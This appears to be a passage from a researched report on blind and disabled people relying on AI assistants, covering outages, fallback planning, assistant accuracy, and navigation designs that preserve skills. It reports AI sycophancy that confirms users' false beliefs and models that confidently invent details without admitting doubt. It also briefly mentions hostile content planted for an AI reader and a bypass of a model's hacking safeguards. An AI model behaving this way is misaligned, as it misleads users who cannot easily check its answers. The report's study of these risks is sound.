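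The collapse also made other medical care harder. When a doctor wanted to check Doerr for a possible brain tumor, he could not find out whether an MRI scan was safe with the implant. When an implant's maker collapses, a person can be left worse off than if they had never had the device. An app that disappears doesn't cause this kind of problem.

### Withdrawal by government order

Anthropic released two closely related models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the US Commerce Department barred the company from giving any foreign national access to them (Fortune, 2026). The order took effect immediately (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. The government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards against use for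 computer hacking, though Anthropic argued that other available models could do the same things.

Users could still use Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored both models the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before and passes them to Opus 4.8. A blind programmer who used Fable 5 for debugging would therefore have found the restored assistant slightly different.

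There is no evidence that the withdrawal harmed disabled users in particular. The models had been available for only three days, so hardly anyone could have come to depend on them. A similar order against a model that had powered a visual assistant for years would be much more disruptive, unless the app's maker could switch to another model quickly.

### How much a second assistant helps

An example with invented numbers shows how much the fallback matters. Suppose someone uses an assistant for six tasks a day, or 2,190 a year, and the service is available 99.5% of the time. It will be unavailable for about 11 tasks a year (0.5% of 2,190). About one of those will go undone if the person's fallback works 90% of the time, compared with six or seven if it works only 40% of the time.

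If the person adds a second, equally reliable assistant and the two fail independently, both will be down for 0.5% of 0.5% of tasks, or about one task every 18 years. But if a fifth of failures have a cause that disables both assistants, both will be down for about two tasks a year, roughly 40 times as many.

| Assistants | Tasks a year with no assistant | Undone if fallback works 90% of the time | Undone if fallback works 40% of the time |
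|---|---|---|---|
| One | 11 | 1.1 | 6.6 |
| Two, independent | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.03 |
| Two, sharing a fifth of failures | 2.2 | 0.2 | 1.3 |

With these numbers, a person with the weaker fallback could reduce the tasks left undone from 6.6 to 1.3 a year by adding the second assistant. Improving the fallback from 40% to 90% would reduce them to 1.1 without a second assistant, so practicing with a cane or keeping in touch with a helpful neighbor could help as much as another app. But if only a tenth of the assistants' failures had a common cause, adding the second assistant would leave about 0.7 tasks undone a year and would be the better choice.

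A fallback has to work when the assistant has failed, which may be harder than working on an ordinary day. Calls to volunteers normally connect within seconds, but someone who counted on them to work 90% of the time would have been wrong on October 20, 2025.

Published availability figures can also mislead. Two days after that outage, Be My Eyes listed 99.83% availability over the previous 90 days for the system that its apps connect to. That equals less than four hours of downtime, but calls had problems for nine hours on one day. The status page listed calls separately, without a percentage. If all nine hours counted as downtime, calls would have been available about 99.6% of the time, close to the figure in the example.

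On May 13, 2026, people who used ChatGPT without logging in lost access completely for about 24 minutes. OpenAI's status page for the incident, *Issues accessing ChatGPT for logged-out users* (2026), lists no problem for anyone else. OpenAI notes there that its availability figures combine all models and types of customer, so one person's experience may differ.

Failures also come in clusters. A service with 99.5% availability is down for almost 44 hours a year. If those hours came in a single outage, the user would lose about 11 tasks in two days and none during the rest of the year. Before it, the user would have gone many months without needing the fallback, long enough for an unpracticed skill to fade.

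### Why services fail together

Apps with different names often depend on the same companies. When a blind person asks a phone what is in front of the camera, the phone sends the question over a mobile network to the app maker's servers, which are usually in a rented data center. Those servers pass it to an AI model that may belong to another company. Two assistants that share any of these stages can fail together. Be My Eyes announced in 2023 that its assistant, Be My AI, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. ChatGPT would have been a poor backup for it at that time, because a fault in OpenAI's systems or a government order against the model could have stopped both.

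Using models from rival companies reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. On November 18, 2025, a fault at the internet company Cloudflare disrupted both ChatGPT and Claude, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025). Cloudflare delivers pages for about 20% of the world's websites. Its data centers are spread across many countries, so losing one should not matter much.

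But all of those data centers use some of the same files. Cloudflare regularly sends its whole network a file that helps it tell human visitors from automated ones (Prince, 2025, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*). A change to a database filled this file with duplicate entries and doubled its size. The file then exceeded a size limit in the software that handles web traffic, and the software failed. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours, and everything was working normally after nearly six.

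Some Be My Eyes users could not complete calls during the same hours. Be My Eyes' *Connectivity Issues With Third-Party Provider* (2025) describes an outage across large parts of the internet, which fits the timing of the Cloudflare fault, but it does not name the provider. *Cloudflare outage impacts thousands, disrupts transit systems, ChatGPT, X and more* (Chapman, 2025) reports that the Cloudflare outage also affected New Jersey's public transportation system. A blind commuter there could have lost an AI assistant, a rival assistant, Be My Eyes volunteers and online train information in one morning. The commuter could still have used a cane, a remembered route, help from station staff or an assistant that runs on the phone without a connection.

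Nobody appears to have measured what share of failures the main visual assistants have in common, so the one-fifth figure in the example could be far too high or too low. Users have no practical way to find out, because companies rarely publish a full list of their suppliers.

### One failure at a road crossing

An availability figure gives the same weight to a failure while reading a soup can as to one at the edge of a busy road. Someone reading a soup can could wait an hour or open a different one, but someone at the road may need an answer within seconds. A one-minute delay, like those on Be My Eyes in June 2026, could matter a great deal there. Availability also doesn't measure accuracy, since a service that gives a confident but false description is still available.

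Suppose that 50 of the person's 2,190 tasks a year involve a road crossing, such as finding the button or checking which way the crosswalk runs. At 99.5% availability, one of those tasks would fail about every four years, so the person could reasonably come to see the assistant as dependable. But if 100,000 people used it in the same way, there would be 25,000 such failures a year. A fallback that worked 90% of the time would still leave someone without help at a crossing 2,500 times a year. Most of these people would probably stop and wait, but some might already be in the road.

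The true rate at crossings is probably worse than average, because people cross roads away from their home Wi-Fi, often after the phone has been running a navigation app for hours. Emergencies can also disable the assistant just as they make the surroundings harder to handle. Haranas describes drone strikes in March 2026 that knocked out power at Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. During a war or a disaster, a blind person might have to get through damaged streets while the phone network and cloud services are failing.

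Barbara Campbell's Argus II had served her well for four years when it shut down in 2013, long before its maker collapsed. She was changing trains in a New York subway station at rush hour and was about to go down a flight of stairs when she heard three beeps and the patches of light and dark disappeared. The implant never worked again. At the top of the stairs, she needed a fallback that she could use immediately.

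## Are people who depend on an assistant easier to mislead?

Blind people have fewer ways than sighted people to notice that an AI has described something wrongly. Many know this and have worked out ways to check. None of the studies described here tested whether companies or fraudsters manipulate disabled people through their assistants, or whether people become easier to mislead as their skills fade.

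### Four ways an assistant can mislead

An honest error is a wrong answer that serves nobody's purpose, such as an assistant reading a 200-milligram dose as 100 milligrams. A sighted person can look at the box again, but a blind person can't tell from the assistant's voice or from the number itself that the dose is wrong.

Flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, means agreeing with users when the facts don't support them. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) lists signs of it in AI models that interpret images, such as describing an image in a way that fits the user's mistaken belief, or switching from the right answer to the user's wrong one without any new visual evidence. A blind person who asks "Is this the blue shirt?" and hears a false yes may take it as independent confirmation. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) found that information tailored to people's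 own hypotheses made them more confident but brought them no closer to the truth.

A provider could also steer users toward products that earn it money without the assistant saying anything false. A blind shopper who asks for a good cereal hears only the brands the assistant mentions, and can't spot a cheaper one on the next shelf as a sighted shopper could. Lachi's glasses left out options by accident when they named only one of several flights.

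A third party can deceive the user even when the assistant is working normally, by putting false or hostile material in something the assistant will read, such as a letter or a web page. Poor printing or an odd logo might warn a sighted reader, but a spoken summary can leave out those clues and repeat the sender's claims in a voice the user trusts.

Users can't easily tell whether a wrong answer is an honest error or flattery. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026), a participant asked an AI whether some cheese had blue mold. The AI said it had none, but a friend nearby could see the mold. This was probably an honest error, but a flattering AI would have given the same answer to someone who hoped to eat the cheese.

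### What disabled users think of AI's accuracy

Between July and October 2025, Silverman, Whistler and colleagues surveyed 1,735 adults in the United States who used AI (*The AI Quagmire*, 2026). Of these, 1,070 reported a disability or health condition, including 368 who were blind or had low vision and 88 who were deaf or hard of hearing. The researchers work for the American Foundation for the Blind, which recruited at least partly through an open call to anyone over 18 living in the country (*New AFB Survey Seeks Better Understanding of AI Usage*). Advocacy groups such as Access Ready Strategic (2025) shared the call. People who answer such a call may not be typical, and 40 percent of the respondents had a master's degree or doctorate.

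Disabled users rated AI image descriptions as more accurate than other users did, but they rated AI captions as less accurate.

| Rating | Descriptions, disabled users | Descriptions, other users | Captions, disabled users | Captions, other users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly accurate | 56.3% | 46.4% | 50.5% | 58.5% |
| Somewhat accurate | 25.9% | 32.0% | 44.5% | 37.0% |

A rough calculation from the number of users suggests that chance alone is unlikely to explain either gap in the "mostly accurate" ratings, though neither gap is much larger than chance could produce. Silverman and colleagues suggest that disabled people are better at detecting errors in captions than in descriptions. This is plausible because a wrong description of a photograph can still make sense, while a wrong caption often turns a sentence into nonsense, and a person with some hearing can compare it with the sound.

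However, the caption ratings are weak evidence about people who can't hear. About 460 disabled respondents used captions. Even if they included all 88 deaf and hard-of-hearing respondents, at least four in five did not report hearing loss. The description ratings are more relevant. If the 290 blind and low-vision description users in Hanuschock and Silverman's report come from the same survey, as seems likely, they made up about three-fifths of the disabled people who rated descriptions. But the survey report gives no separate accuracy ratings for blind or deaf users.

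Blind users may also rate descriptions highly because the descriptions usually do what they need. In *Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026), 11 blind people recorded 418 interactions with Be My AI, and most were successful. Blind people also can't compare a description with the picture, as sighted people can, and may instead compare it with having no description or with the much worse tools of a few years ago. When Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues tested an older kind of AI description, blind and low-vision users rated their satisfaction at 2.76 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.13 for a newer kind.

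Reports of harm don't clearly support the idea that description errors go unnoticed. Roughly 19% of disabled description users told Silverman and colleagues about a mistake that had hurt them or made their life harder, compared with about 9% of other users. For captions, the figures were about 16% and 6%. So disabled users did notice many harmful mistakes in descriptions. They may also have depended on the descriptions more, which would make each mistake more likely to harm them.

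A smaller study tested more directly whether blind people miss these errors. In *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People* (2024), 20 blind or low-vision people and 20 sighted people judged answers to questions about photographs, written by two AI models, GPT-4V and Gemini, and by human experts. Sighted people who could see the photograph rated Gemini's answers as less correct because some contained false information. Blind and low-vision people found the answers from all three sources plausible, with an average score of 0.84 out of 1. They trusted Gemini partly because it expressed doubt less often than GPT-4V and the experts did. These were 2024 models, but the result supports the foundation's reading better than the foundation's own survey does.

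### How often assistants are wrong

The most serious errors in the foundation's survey are ones that people caught. One person used AI to read the instructions on a tube of skin medication, and it told them to "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day." Another used it to read and complete tax forms that didn't work with a screen reader, and a human check found errors that would have caused serious filing mistakes. People can't report errors they didn't notice, so measuring error rates requires someone to compare the AI's answers with the pictures.

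Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues studied 20 blind and low-vision people who used an app based on OpenAI's GPT-4o for two weeks in late 2024. The app described each photo in one sentence, and the user could then ask questions about it. The descriptions were very accurate, but the answers were much less so. Of 549 questions that could be answered from the photos, the app gave at least partly false answers to 22.2% and declined to answer 10.8%. It also ignored or failed to process some. Of the answers it did give, 26% contained something false.

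The app's error rate was particularly high for questions about text and graphics. It gave wrong addresses, cooking times and medication doses, which people can't easily check by common sense. It refused to read some letters because it classed them as sensitive, but it gave confident answers when text was illegible.

Participants nevertheless rated the app's trustworthiness at 3.76 out of 5 on average. They typically gave low ratings after acting on a wrong answer or asking a sighted person, so discovering an error lowered their trust, but errors they missed presumably did not. All of them were experienced users of such apps, and the researchers had told them not to base critical decisions on the app alone.

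GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones have improved quickly on at least one difficult task. *Learning to Read Braille* (2026) tested how well models read braille from photographs. The table shows its results beside those for GPT-4o, but the tasks are too different to compare the two studies directly.

| Model | Task | Wrong or missing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | Describing a photo in one sentence | 8.2% |
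| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | Answering questions about a photo | 22.2% wrong, 10.8% declined |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | Answering questions about text and graphics | 34.6% wrong, 17.9% declined |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Reading one braille word | 72.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Reading one braille word | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Reading several braille words | 94.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Reading several braille words | 58.6% |

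The two newer models also failed in different ways. GPT-5.6 Sol answered "hello world" for eight unrelated images. GPT-6.1 Sol repeated wrong guesses much less often but frequently left out words or produced nothing. For a blind user, no output is safer than a wrong guess because it shows that something went wrong.

Confident guessing was common in a 2025 study that tested 13 freely available models on questions about images, including some that the image could not answer. Anders Søgaard, one of the researchers, says in *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it* (Hildebrandt, 2026) that "the most difficult questions receive the most confident answers." If so, an assistant's tone is least helpful on difficult questions, when users most need to know whether to check the answer.

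### How blind people check

Some blind people check an AI's answers more carefully when more is at stake. In *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (Sakib, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one of the six interviewees double-checks anything about medicine but doesn't care whether a can of soda is Coke or Pepsi. *Misfitting With AI* (2024, 26 participants) describes blind people checking answers by experimenting with the AI, using their other senses, comparing devices and asking sighted people.

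Touch can expose errors about shape and material. When Padma Reddy and colleagues gave ChatGPT a photo of an assembly manual, it wrongly described one part as a metal mesh. Someone holding the part could feel the mistake. But touch can't reveal a misread expiry date unless the date is also in braille or raised print.

Context helps people catch answers that make no sense, such as instructions to chew an ointment, but it helps much less with a wrong dose that sounds reasonable. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, use a mathematical model to show that checking mainly surprising answers can encourage flattery. In their model, a company wants its AI to look as reliable as it advertises, and users don't know how reliable the AI is on their topic. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than others, the company does best by making some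 answers closer to what users already believe. If users check all answers equally often, it does best by exaggerating how far answers differ from those beliefs. This theoretical result doesn't show that any company behaves this way, but it suggests a weakness in relying on context, because people are least likely to check errors that fit their expectations.

Taking more photos is another common method. One person interviewed by Sakib and colleagues takes three or four from different angles and accepts the AI's answer if it is "bottle" three times. This helps when the problem is glare or a bad angle. Suppose these problems independently cause a wrong reading in one photo out of ten. Three photos would then all be wrong once in a thousand times. But if the model misreads a label from every angle, three matching answers are no more reliable than one.

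A second model can reveal errors that the first would repeat. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, asked 15 blind people to point out unreliable claims in descriptions of difficult images. The participants found an average of 0.53 per image with one description, 2.24 with nine descriptions from GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 2.62 with a summary of where the nine agreed and disagreed. About three-quarters of the claims they flagged with one description were false or speculative, and the share was similar with the summary, so they weren't just becoming suspicious of everything. Their average rating of the AI's reliability fell from 5.78 out of 7 with one description to 3.93 with the summary.

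The researchers chose ambiguous images, so comparing models would probably reveal less in everyday use. Two apps can also use the same model, so checking one against the other could repeat the same mistake.

A barcode is a better check on a product's identity because it doesn't depend on the AI's reading of the picture. One of the people Sakib and colleagues interviewed scans a can's barcode first, then checks whether the AI also says the can contains beans. Another calls a human volunteer instead when the AI gives strange answers about money or documents.

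Calling a person is often the best check, but that person then sees the document, so privacy affects which checks people are willing to use. 75% of disabled respondents and 69% of others told Silverman and colleagues that they preferred a human to a chatbot for technical support that required information such as an account number. For reading sensitive material, 60% of blind and low-vision users preferred the AI to a human reader if the AI neither saved nor shared the images, but only 16% did if it shared them with a technology company. So some blind people may use the AI to read private papers such as a bank statement or a medical letter because they don't want anyone else to see them, even though an undetected error in these papers could do serious harm.

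People may also fail to check because they blame themselves. Sakib and colleagues found that users often blamed small errors on poor lighting or a badly aimed camera, and so kept trusting the AI. But blind users aren't generally naive about AI. In interviews by Zhao and colleagues, all seven of the interviewees who had used AI assistants were frustrated by unreliable answers. One complained that when the AI couldn't see something clearly, it filled in the details without telling her.

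### Is there evidence of deliberate manipulation?

The failures described so far were mostly unintended errors, though some may have been flattery. Flattery can also do serious harm without anyone intending it. Four people who had used AI for therapy or mental health support told Silverman and colleagues about harms to safety, including AI support for delusions or suicidal thinking. These reports show that a chatbot can strengthen a dangerous belief, but not that a company set out to exploit disabled users.

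Some respondents to the survey also wondered whether companies used their information for profiling or targeted advertising. This is evidence of distrust, but to show manipulation, researchers would have to find that an assistant favored a paying company's products and that this changed what disabled people bought or did.

AI agents that send messages and buy things could make steering harder to notice. Sakib and colleagues argue that a sighted user can watch an agent work and interrupt it, while a blind user has no equivalent way to monitor it. An error in step two of ten could affect every later step before the user heard anything. Taking more photos wouldn't help, and a volunteer couldn't undo a purchase. Their argument is reasonable but somewhat overstated, since a screen reader can read out an order if the agent pauses before paying and the page is accessible. It also goes beyond their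 interviews, which concerned identifying objects and getting help with decisions.

Research on advertising in assistants, purchases by agents and persuasion by chatbots may show how easily people in general can be steered. Findings from sighted users would not show how easily blind people can be steered, because a sighted user may notice a "sponsored" label or a cheaper alternative that the assistant leaves out. Similarly, proof that hostile material aimed at an AI can mislead it would not show how often such material reaches disabled users, or how often they act on the result.

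Relying on people carries risks too. Someone who reads a blind person's mail or counts out their change can lie, and an AI that identifies banknotes lets the blind person check. An assistant could therefore protect its user from a dishonest helper while giving a company more influence over that user. But a single change to a popular assistant could mislead all of its users, far more people than a dishonest neighbor could deceive.

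### Would losing a skill make it worse?

Some skills that serve as a fallback also help people notice errors. A traveler with a good mental map can tell that an app has sent them the wrong way, and a braille reader can check an AI's answer against a braille label. People who lose such skills, or never learn them, have one less way to check. Skill loss therefore plausibly makes people easier to mislead, but none of the studies described here measured this.

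Heavy use could also make people harder to mislead. In Chen and colleagues' study, participants with more experience with AI descriptions knew more about the errors they tend to contain. One had learned that Be My AI used to be very bad with numbers. People learn this by using the tool, although their knowledge can become outdated when the model changes.

Losing skills to an AI assistant may make little difference to how easily blind people can be misled about ordinary print. A blind person who has never used an AI can't read the dose on a printed medicine box either, and has to trust whoever reads it aloud.

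## Can an assistant be designed so that its user keeps the skill and a way out?

Designers can build a navigation assistant that helps people remember more of the places it takes them through. But the best experiments tested sighted people and measured memory of one route or area, so they don't show that any design preserves the ability to learn a new place unaided. The case for features that give users a way out when an assistant fails rests more on engineering judgment than on trials.

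### Directions that name landmarks

Directions can mention a building at the turn instead of just the next intersection. Gramann, Hoepner and Karrer-Gauss (2017) tested this in *Modified Navigation Instructions for Spatial Navigation Assistance Systems*. In a driving simulator, 46 people followed directions through a virtual city for about eight minutes. One group heard standard instructions. Another heard the name of a landmark at each turn and a remark about it, such as "Here you can attend concerts." For a third group, the remark mentioned something personal, such as the driver's favorite movie.

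Everyone then drove the same route without directions. People who had heard standard instructions made 4.9 navigation errors on average, compared with 2.3 in the landmark group and 1.5 in the personal group. The last two figures did not differ significantly, so the personal remarks may have added nothing.

That test took place within an hour, but the benefit seems to last longer. In *Landmark-based navigation instructions improve incidental spatial knowledge acquisition in real-world environments*, Wunderlich and Gramann (2021) had people walk through a real city. Those who heard landmark instructions remembered the route better, including in an experiment that tested them two weeks later.

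A concert hall is a poor landmark for someone who can't see it. Mobility instructors choose landmarks that a person can find with a cane or by ear, such as the electricity box in the Dutch example. An app could store the same kind of landmark, but none of these experiments tried that.

An AI model can also pick landmarks from a phone's camera as the person walks. Lystbæk, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Navig-AI-tion*, tested this with 12 sighted people who wore a phone on a helmet. The model took 3.3 seconds to respond on average, while a walker covers about 4.5 meters. It sometimes confused left and right, and it could choose an ambiguous landmark, such as a tree in a park full of trees. With landmarks alone, people strayed from the route at least as often as with Google Maps' spoken directions, yet nine of the 12 ranked Google Maps last. Lystbæk and colleagues suggest finding landmarks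 before the trip from stored street images, which would cut the delay and save battery, though a landmark might have disappeared since the images were taken.

### A sound from the destination

A sound beacon lets the user navigate without turn-by-turn directions. The phone uses its position and compass to play a sound through headphones that seems to come from the direction of the destination, and the user chooses which streets to take. In Scientific American's *How GPS Weakens Memory*, the developers of Soundscape, a Microsoft app that worked this way, compare using it to walking toward a church bell. They designed the app for blind people, and one of the developers, Amos Miller, is blind.

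Clemenson, Maselli and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking GPS navigation*, tested Soundscape with 53 sighted people at Microsoft's headquarters. Of these, 24 were interns who had arrived less than three weeks earlier, and the others had worked there for at least six months. Within each group, the researchers randomly assigned people to the beacon or to turn-by-turn directions, which an experimenter read aloud. After visiting five places, participants pointed toward each one from the starting point and from a spot new to them, then marked all five on an unlabeled map. The table gives their average errors.

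| Group | Directions | Pointing from the start | Pointing from a new spot | Marking the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | Spoken turns | 36.7° | 51.2° | 178 m |
| Newcomers | Sound beacon | 16.9° | 34.1° | 86 m |
| Experienced staff | Spoken turns | 20.6° | 35.2° | 108 m |
| Experienced staff | Sound beacon | 22.3° | 31.3° | 88 m |

After one walk with the beacon, newcomers knew the locations of the five places about as well as experienced staff did. People using the beacon walked about 2.3 kilometers, no farther than the others. But newcomers' pointing did not improve significantly more after a walk with the beacon than after one with spoken turn-by-turn directions. The study also had fewer people than the 80 the researchers calculated they needed, and Microsoft was testing its own app.

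The benefit probably comes from choosing the way rather than from the sound. Lystbæk and colleagues also added a sound to their landmark directions that came from the next turn and played only when the walker faced the wrong way. People strayed less often with it, but afterwards they pointed to places along the route no more accurately than after using Google Maps. The test had only 12 people, so it could have missed a modest improvement.

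Blind people may benefit less from a beacon than sighted people, although Microsoft built Soundscape for them. In *How path integration abilities of blind people change in different exploration conditions*, blind participants reproduced simple paths better after being guided than after walking toward sounds by themselves, which required them to listen, move and keep track of their orientation at the same time. A straight line to the destination may also cross a river or a road with no crossing. Blind people in the *StreetNav* study took long detours when they had only a straight-line direction, so choosing a route could be a much greater burden for them than it was for Microsoft's interns.

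### Rehearsal, practice and fading help

In *Virtual Navigation for Blind People* (Guerreiro, Kitani and colleagues, 2020), 14 blind people practiced routes at home on a phone for three days. They then walked real routes, both unassisted and with NavCog, an accurate navigation app. They could use what they had learned to complete 60-meter routes unassisted. With NavCog on, though, they tended to follow it and use their own knowledge less, and the rehearsal no longer made a significant difference. If people want to practice finding their own way, the app has to stop giving directions some of the time.

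Rehearsal tools are still incomplete. *StreetReaderAI* (2025) describes a system that lets blind people explore street images by talking to an AI. The system could not yet take them along a route from start to destination. Users also wanted to save notes about places and retrieve them on a phone while walking.

A raised paper map is an older way to prepare for a trip, and it needs no battery. *Adults' spatial scaling of tactile maps* cites studies in which blind adults who had used one found their way faster and more accurately than those who had learned the route by walking it or listening to a guide. An assistant could produce such a map beforehand, but embossing it takes special equipment.

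An app could also offer a practice mode in which it speaks only if the user asks or goes wrong. Using this mode would take effort. When the drivers in Gramann and colleagues' study repeated the route without directions, their average rating of mental demand rose from 40 to 67 out of 100.

Help can also fade automatically. Gramann and colleagues describe "scaffolded" systems that give less detailed directions as the user gets to know an area. An app might announce every turn on the first walk, but by the fifth only the turn the user usually misses. Remembering the rest is good practice, but the effort leaves drivers with less attention for controlling the car, and a blind pedestrian needs that attention for traffic. The system also has to be able to increase help again, because a person whose sight is getting worse may need more on the tenth walk than on the first.

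None of the studies described here tested gradually reducing help for disabled users. The guarded tutor in the Turkish classrooms withheld answers from the start instead of reducing its help over time.

### Three weeks with a museum robot

Under shared control, the user and the machine each make some of the decisions. *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (Hata, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a suitcase-shaped robot that guides a blind person around a museum. When people blocked the way, the user could speak to them or press a button to make the robot say "Excuse me, please move." Another button made it ask for help. Five blind people and one with low vision each walked with the robot for about an hour a week for three weeks.

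On average, participants left the talking to the robot in 48% of interactions in the first week and 77% in each of the next two weeks, but individuals varied widely. An 18-year-old woman who found it hard to approach strangers used the robot's voice every time. A 21-year-old man who wanted to do the same things as sighted people never used it in the first week. He used it in 57% of interactions in the second week, when the museum was noisy, and in 12.5% in the third.

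Letting people choose between speaking and delegating doesn't guarantee that they keep practicing. By the third week, four of the six used the robot's voice more than 90% of the time, often because it was louder than their own. Hata and colleagues didn't test whether anyone became worse at asking for help or finding the way without the robot, and three hours of walking would be too little to show a decline. The robot may not have replaced any practice for the 18-year-old, because she said she could not easily ask strangers for help when lost.

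Participants got better at judging when to step in. They learned that small movements back and forth meant the robot was looking for a path, so they waited. But in the third week, the robot sometimes got stuck at a slanted wall and kept announcing a wall. Participants had to call for help and explain the problem before an actor working for the researchers moved it. Several said they would be uncomfortable asking strangers to do this, especially because the robot was heavy. It also looks like luggage, so people nearby may not realize that its owner is blind, which they would if they saw a white cane.

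### Keeping a way out

A robot should at least announce when it is stuck, which is what Bainbridge meant by failing obviously. A phone app can also check its battery, connection and response time, and warn the user before they leave home. Early warning can't catch everything, since about half of the failed implants in Seoul failed without any sign of trouble. People also learn to wait when alerts are frequent. Participants in the museum acted on 24% to 71% of the robot's obstacle alerts, depending on the person and the week. One reason they didn't act on the rest is that the robot often found its own way past.

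An AI model that runs on the phone keeps working when the connection fails. It has to fit in the phone's memory, so it usually describes scenes less well than a model in a data center, and running it drains the battery. An assistant could also switch to a reduced mode that keeps a few essential functions, such as reading printed text, identifying banknotes and giving the direction home. Users need to know beforehand which functions will remain, so the app should let them turn this mode on and try it.

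A useful reduced mode may need very little. Steinbrook explains in *Audio annotations for the real world* that Soundscape works from the phone's position and compass heading, without a camera, so it can name a street that has no sign. It would complement camera glasses well because it can keep working when the camera fails, although it still depends on the phone and map data.

Be My Eyes users can already reach a human with one tap, but the volunteer who answers knows nothing about what the user has been doing. An app could pass on the destination, the last known position and the last few pictures. This would reveal more about the user to a stranger, so the user should decide each time whether to share it. A video call also needs an internet connection. Without one, the app could offer an ordinary phone call, or play a loud request for help like the robot's, which needs no network.

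Every answer and warning should also exist as text that a screen reader can send to a braille display. A user in a noisy room could then check the digits of a dose. ChatGPT's warning against using live video for navigation was not available in this form.

People build up labels, saved places and route notes that would take a long time to recreate. An export function would let them take these to another app, though the file could show a thief where a blind person lives and walks. Exporting also helps only if another app exists, as Soundscape's closure shows. According to Microsoft, installed copies worked only until the end of August 2023. The company also released the code for anyone to use, and Steinbrook describes three groups that built successors, including an Android version that users had long requested. But somebody has to run the servers, and Double Tap's *Soundscape Lands on Android*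 reports that long-term funding remains a challenge.

These features are sensible, but none of the studies described here measured how much they help disabled people when an assistant fails.

### Answers that users can check

An assistant can help users catch its mistakes by stating its doubts, comparing several answers, or pointing to something they can feel or hear. Users' ratings are a poor guide to whether this works. The museum robot's designers told its AI model not to use phrases such as "I do not know" when explaining why the robot had stopped. The robot often could not tell a line of people from a crowd, so its user might ask people to move when the right thing was to wait. Participants' ratings of how well they understood their surroundings from its descriptions still rose over the three weeks, but their confidence in deciding what to do did not rise significantly.

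Admitting doubt can make a better assistant less popular, because users may trust a less accurate one that hedges less, as some blind people did with Gemini. Admitting doubt helps only if it's selective, because a user who hears "this may be wrong" after every answer doesn't know which answers to check.

Comparing several answers has better support, since it helped the blind participants in Chen, Iyer and Pavel's study find unreliable claims. But the researchers had asked the participants to look for errors, and the participants did not have to act on what they heard. Listening to several descriptions of a soup can would also be tedious. An assistant could compare the descriptions silently and alert the user only when they disagree about something important, such as a number.

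Touch lets users check an assistant's answers without relying on its tone. *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* describes a map that blind people explore through touch and sound while asking an AI about it. If the AI places a pharmacy north of the station, the user can feel for both on the map. Users also found places they hadn't known to ask about. But if the map is wrong and the AI relies on it, the AI's answer will match the map and the user won't notice the error.

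### Finishing a walk after the connection drops

Suppose a woman who uses a cane is walking 900 meters from a bus stop to a clinic she has never visited. Her assistant gets each direction from a server and sends camera pictures to an AI model in a data center. Halfway there, the connection drops, and she has only the last instruction.

A redesigned assistant would do most of its work before she left home. It would use Wi-Fi to download a map of the area, the route in both directions and the clinic's phone number. It would choose landmarks she can find without sight, such as a bus shelter or a change from paving to gravel. It would also warn her if the battery might not last for the trip there and back and a phone call. She could rehearse the route on her phone the night before.

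On the street, the phone would name each landmark just before she reached it and otherwise stay quiet. Stored landmarks would spare her the 3.3-second delay that Lystbæk and colleagues measured, during which a cane user walking at the standard speed covers about 3.6 meters. If the connection dropped, she would feel a distinct vibration and hear that descriptions had stopped but the route still worked. The phone could still find her position because GPS signals come from satellites. If she lost the route, she could turn on the beacon and choose her own way toward the clinic.

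| What she needs | Connection lost | Phone dead |
|---|---|---|
| Steps and curbs | Cane | Cane |
| Next turn | Stored landmarks | Memory, if she rehearsed |
| Direction of the clinic | Sound beacon | Sun, wind and traffic |
| Printed signs | Basic text reading on the phone | Passers-by |
| The right door | Stored notes, or a call to the clinic if calls still work | Passers-by |

The stored map would not show scaffolding that went up that morning, and GPS would bring her near the clinic but not to the door. She would still have to judge every crossing with her own hearing and cane. If the battery ran out, a second app on the same phone would not help. To test the redesign, researchers could cut the connection halfway through the trip for users of both versions and count how many reach the clinic.

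### The cost of effort

Many disabled people already spend more time and energy on ordinary tasks than other people do, and a tool that makes them work for its help adds to this. Tang and colleagues warn that AI can create new work for disabled people, for example when they have to collect data and adjust a model to personalize a tool. An app that made blind users collect their own landmarks, or pass a test before it gave full directions, would also add work, even though no one expects sighted drivers who follow GPS to practice.

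The time that practice takes is a strong objection to making it compulsory. Suppose that rehearsing a route takes ten minutes and the connection drops on one trip in 50. Someone who rehearsed every trip would do more than eight hours of rehearsal for each dropped connection. Few people would accept that, but rehearsal could be worthwhile for a new route to work, which they will walk hundreds of times.

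The objection is much weaker when the app does the extra work. Downloading a map uses storage but takes almost none of the user's attention. Drivers studied by Gramann and colleagues did not report significantly higher mental demand with landmark directions, although the differences between the groups came close to significance. Blind walkers might find longer directions more tiring because they also have to listen to traffic.

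The fairest design would therefore prepare for failure automatically, make practice optional and restore full help with a single command. It would suit both the man in the museum who wanted to speak for himself and the woman who did not. But perhaps few people would turn on a practice mode, and those who did might be the ones who would have practiced anyway. Designers should still leave the choice to users, though they can't count on a practice mode to preserve everyone's skills.

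## Who should keep the fallback ready: the user, the maker or the state?

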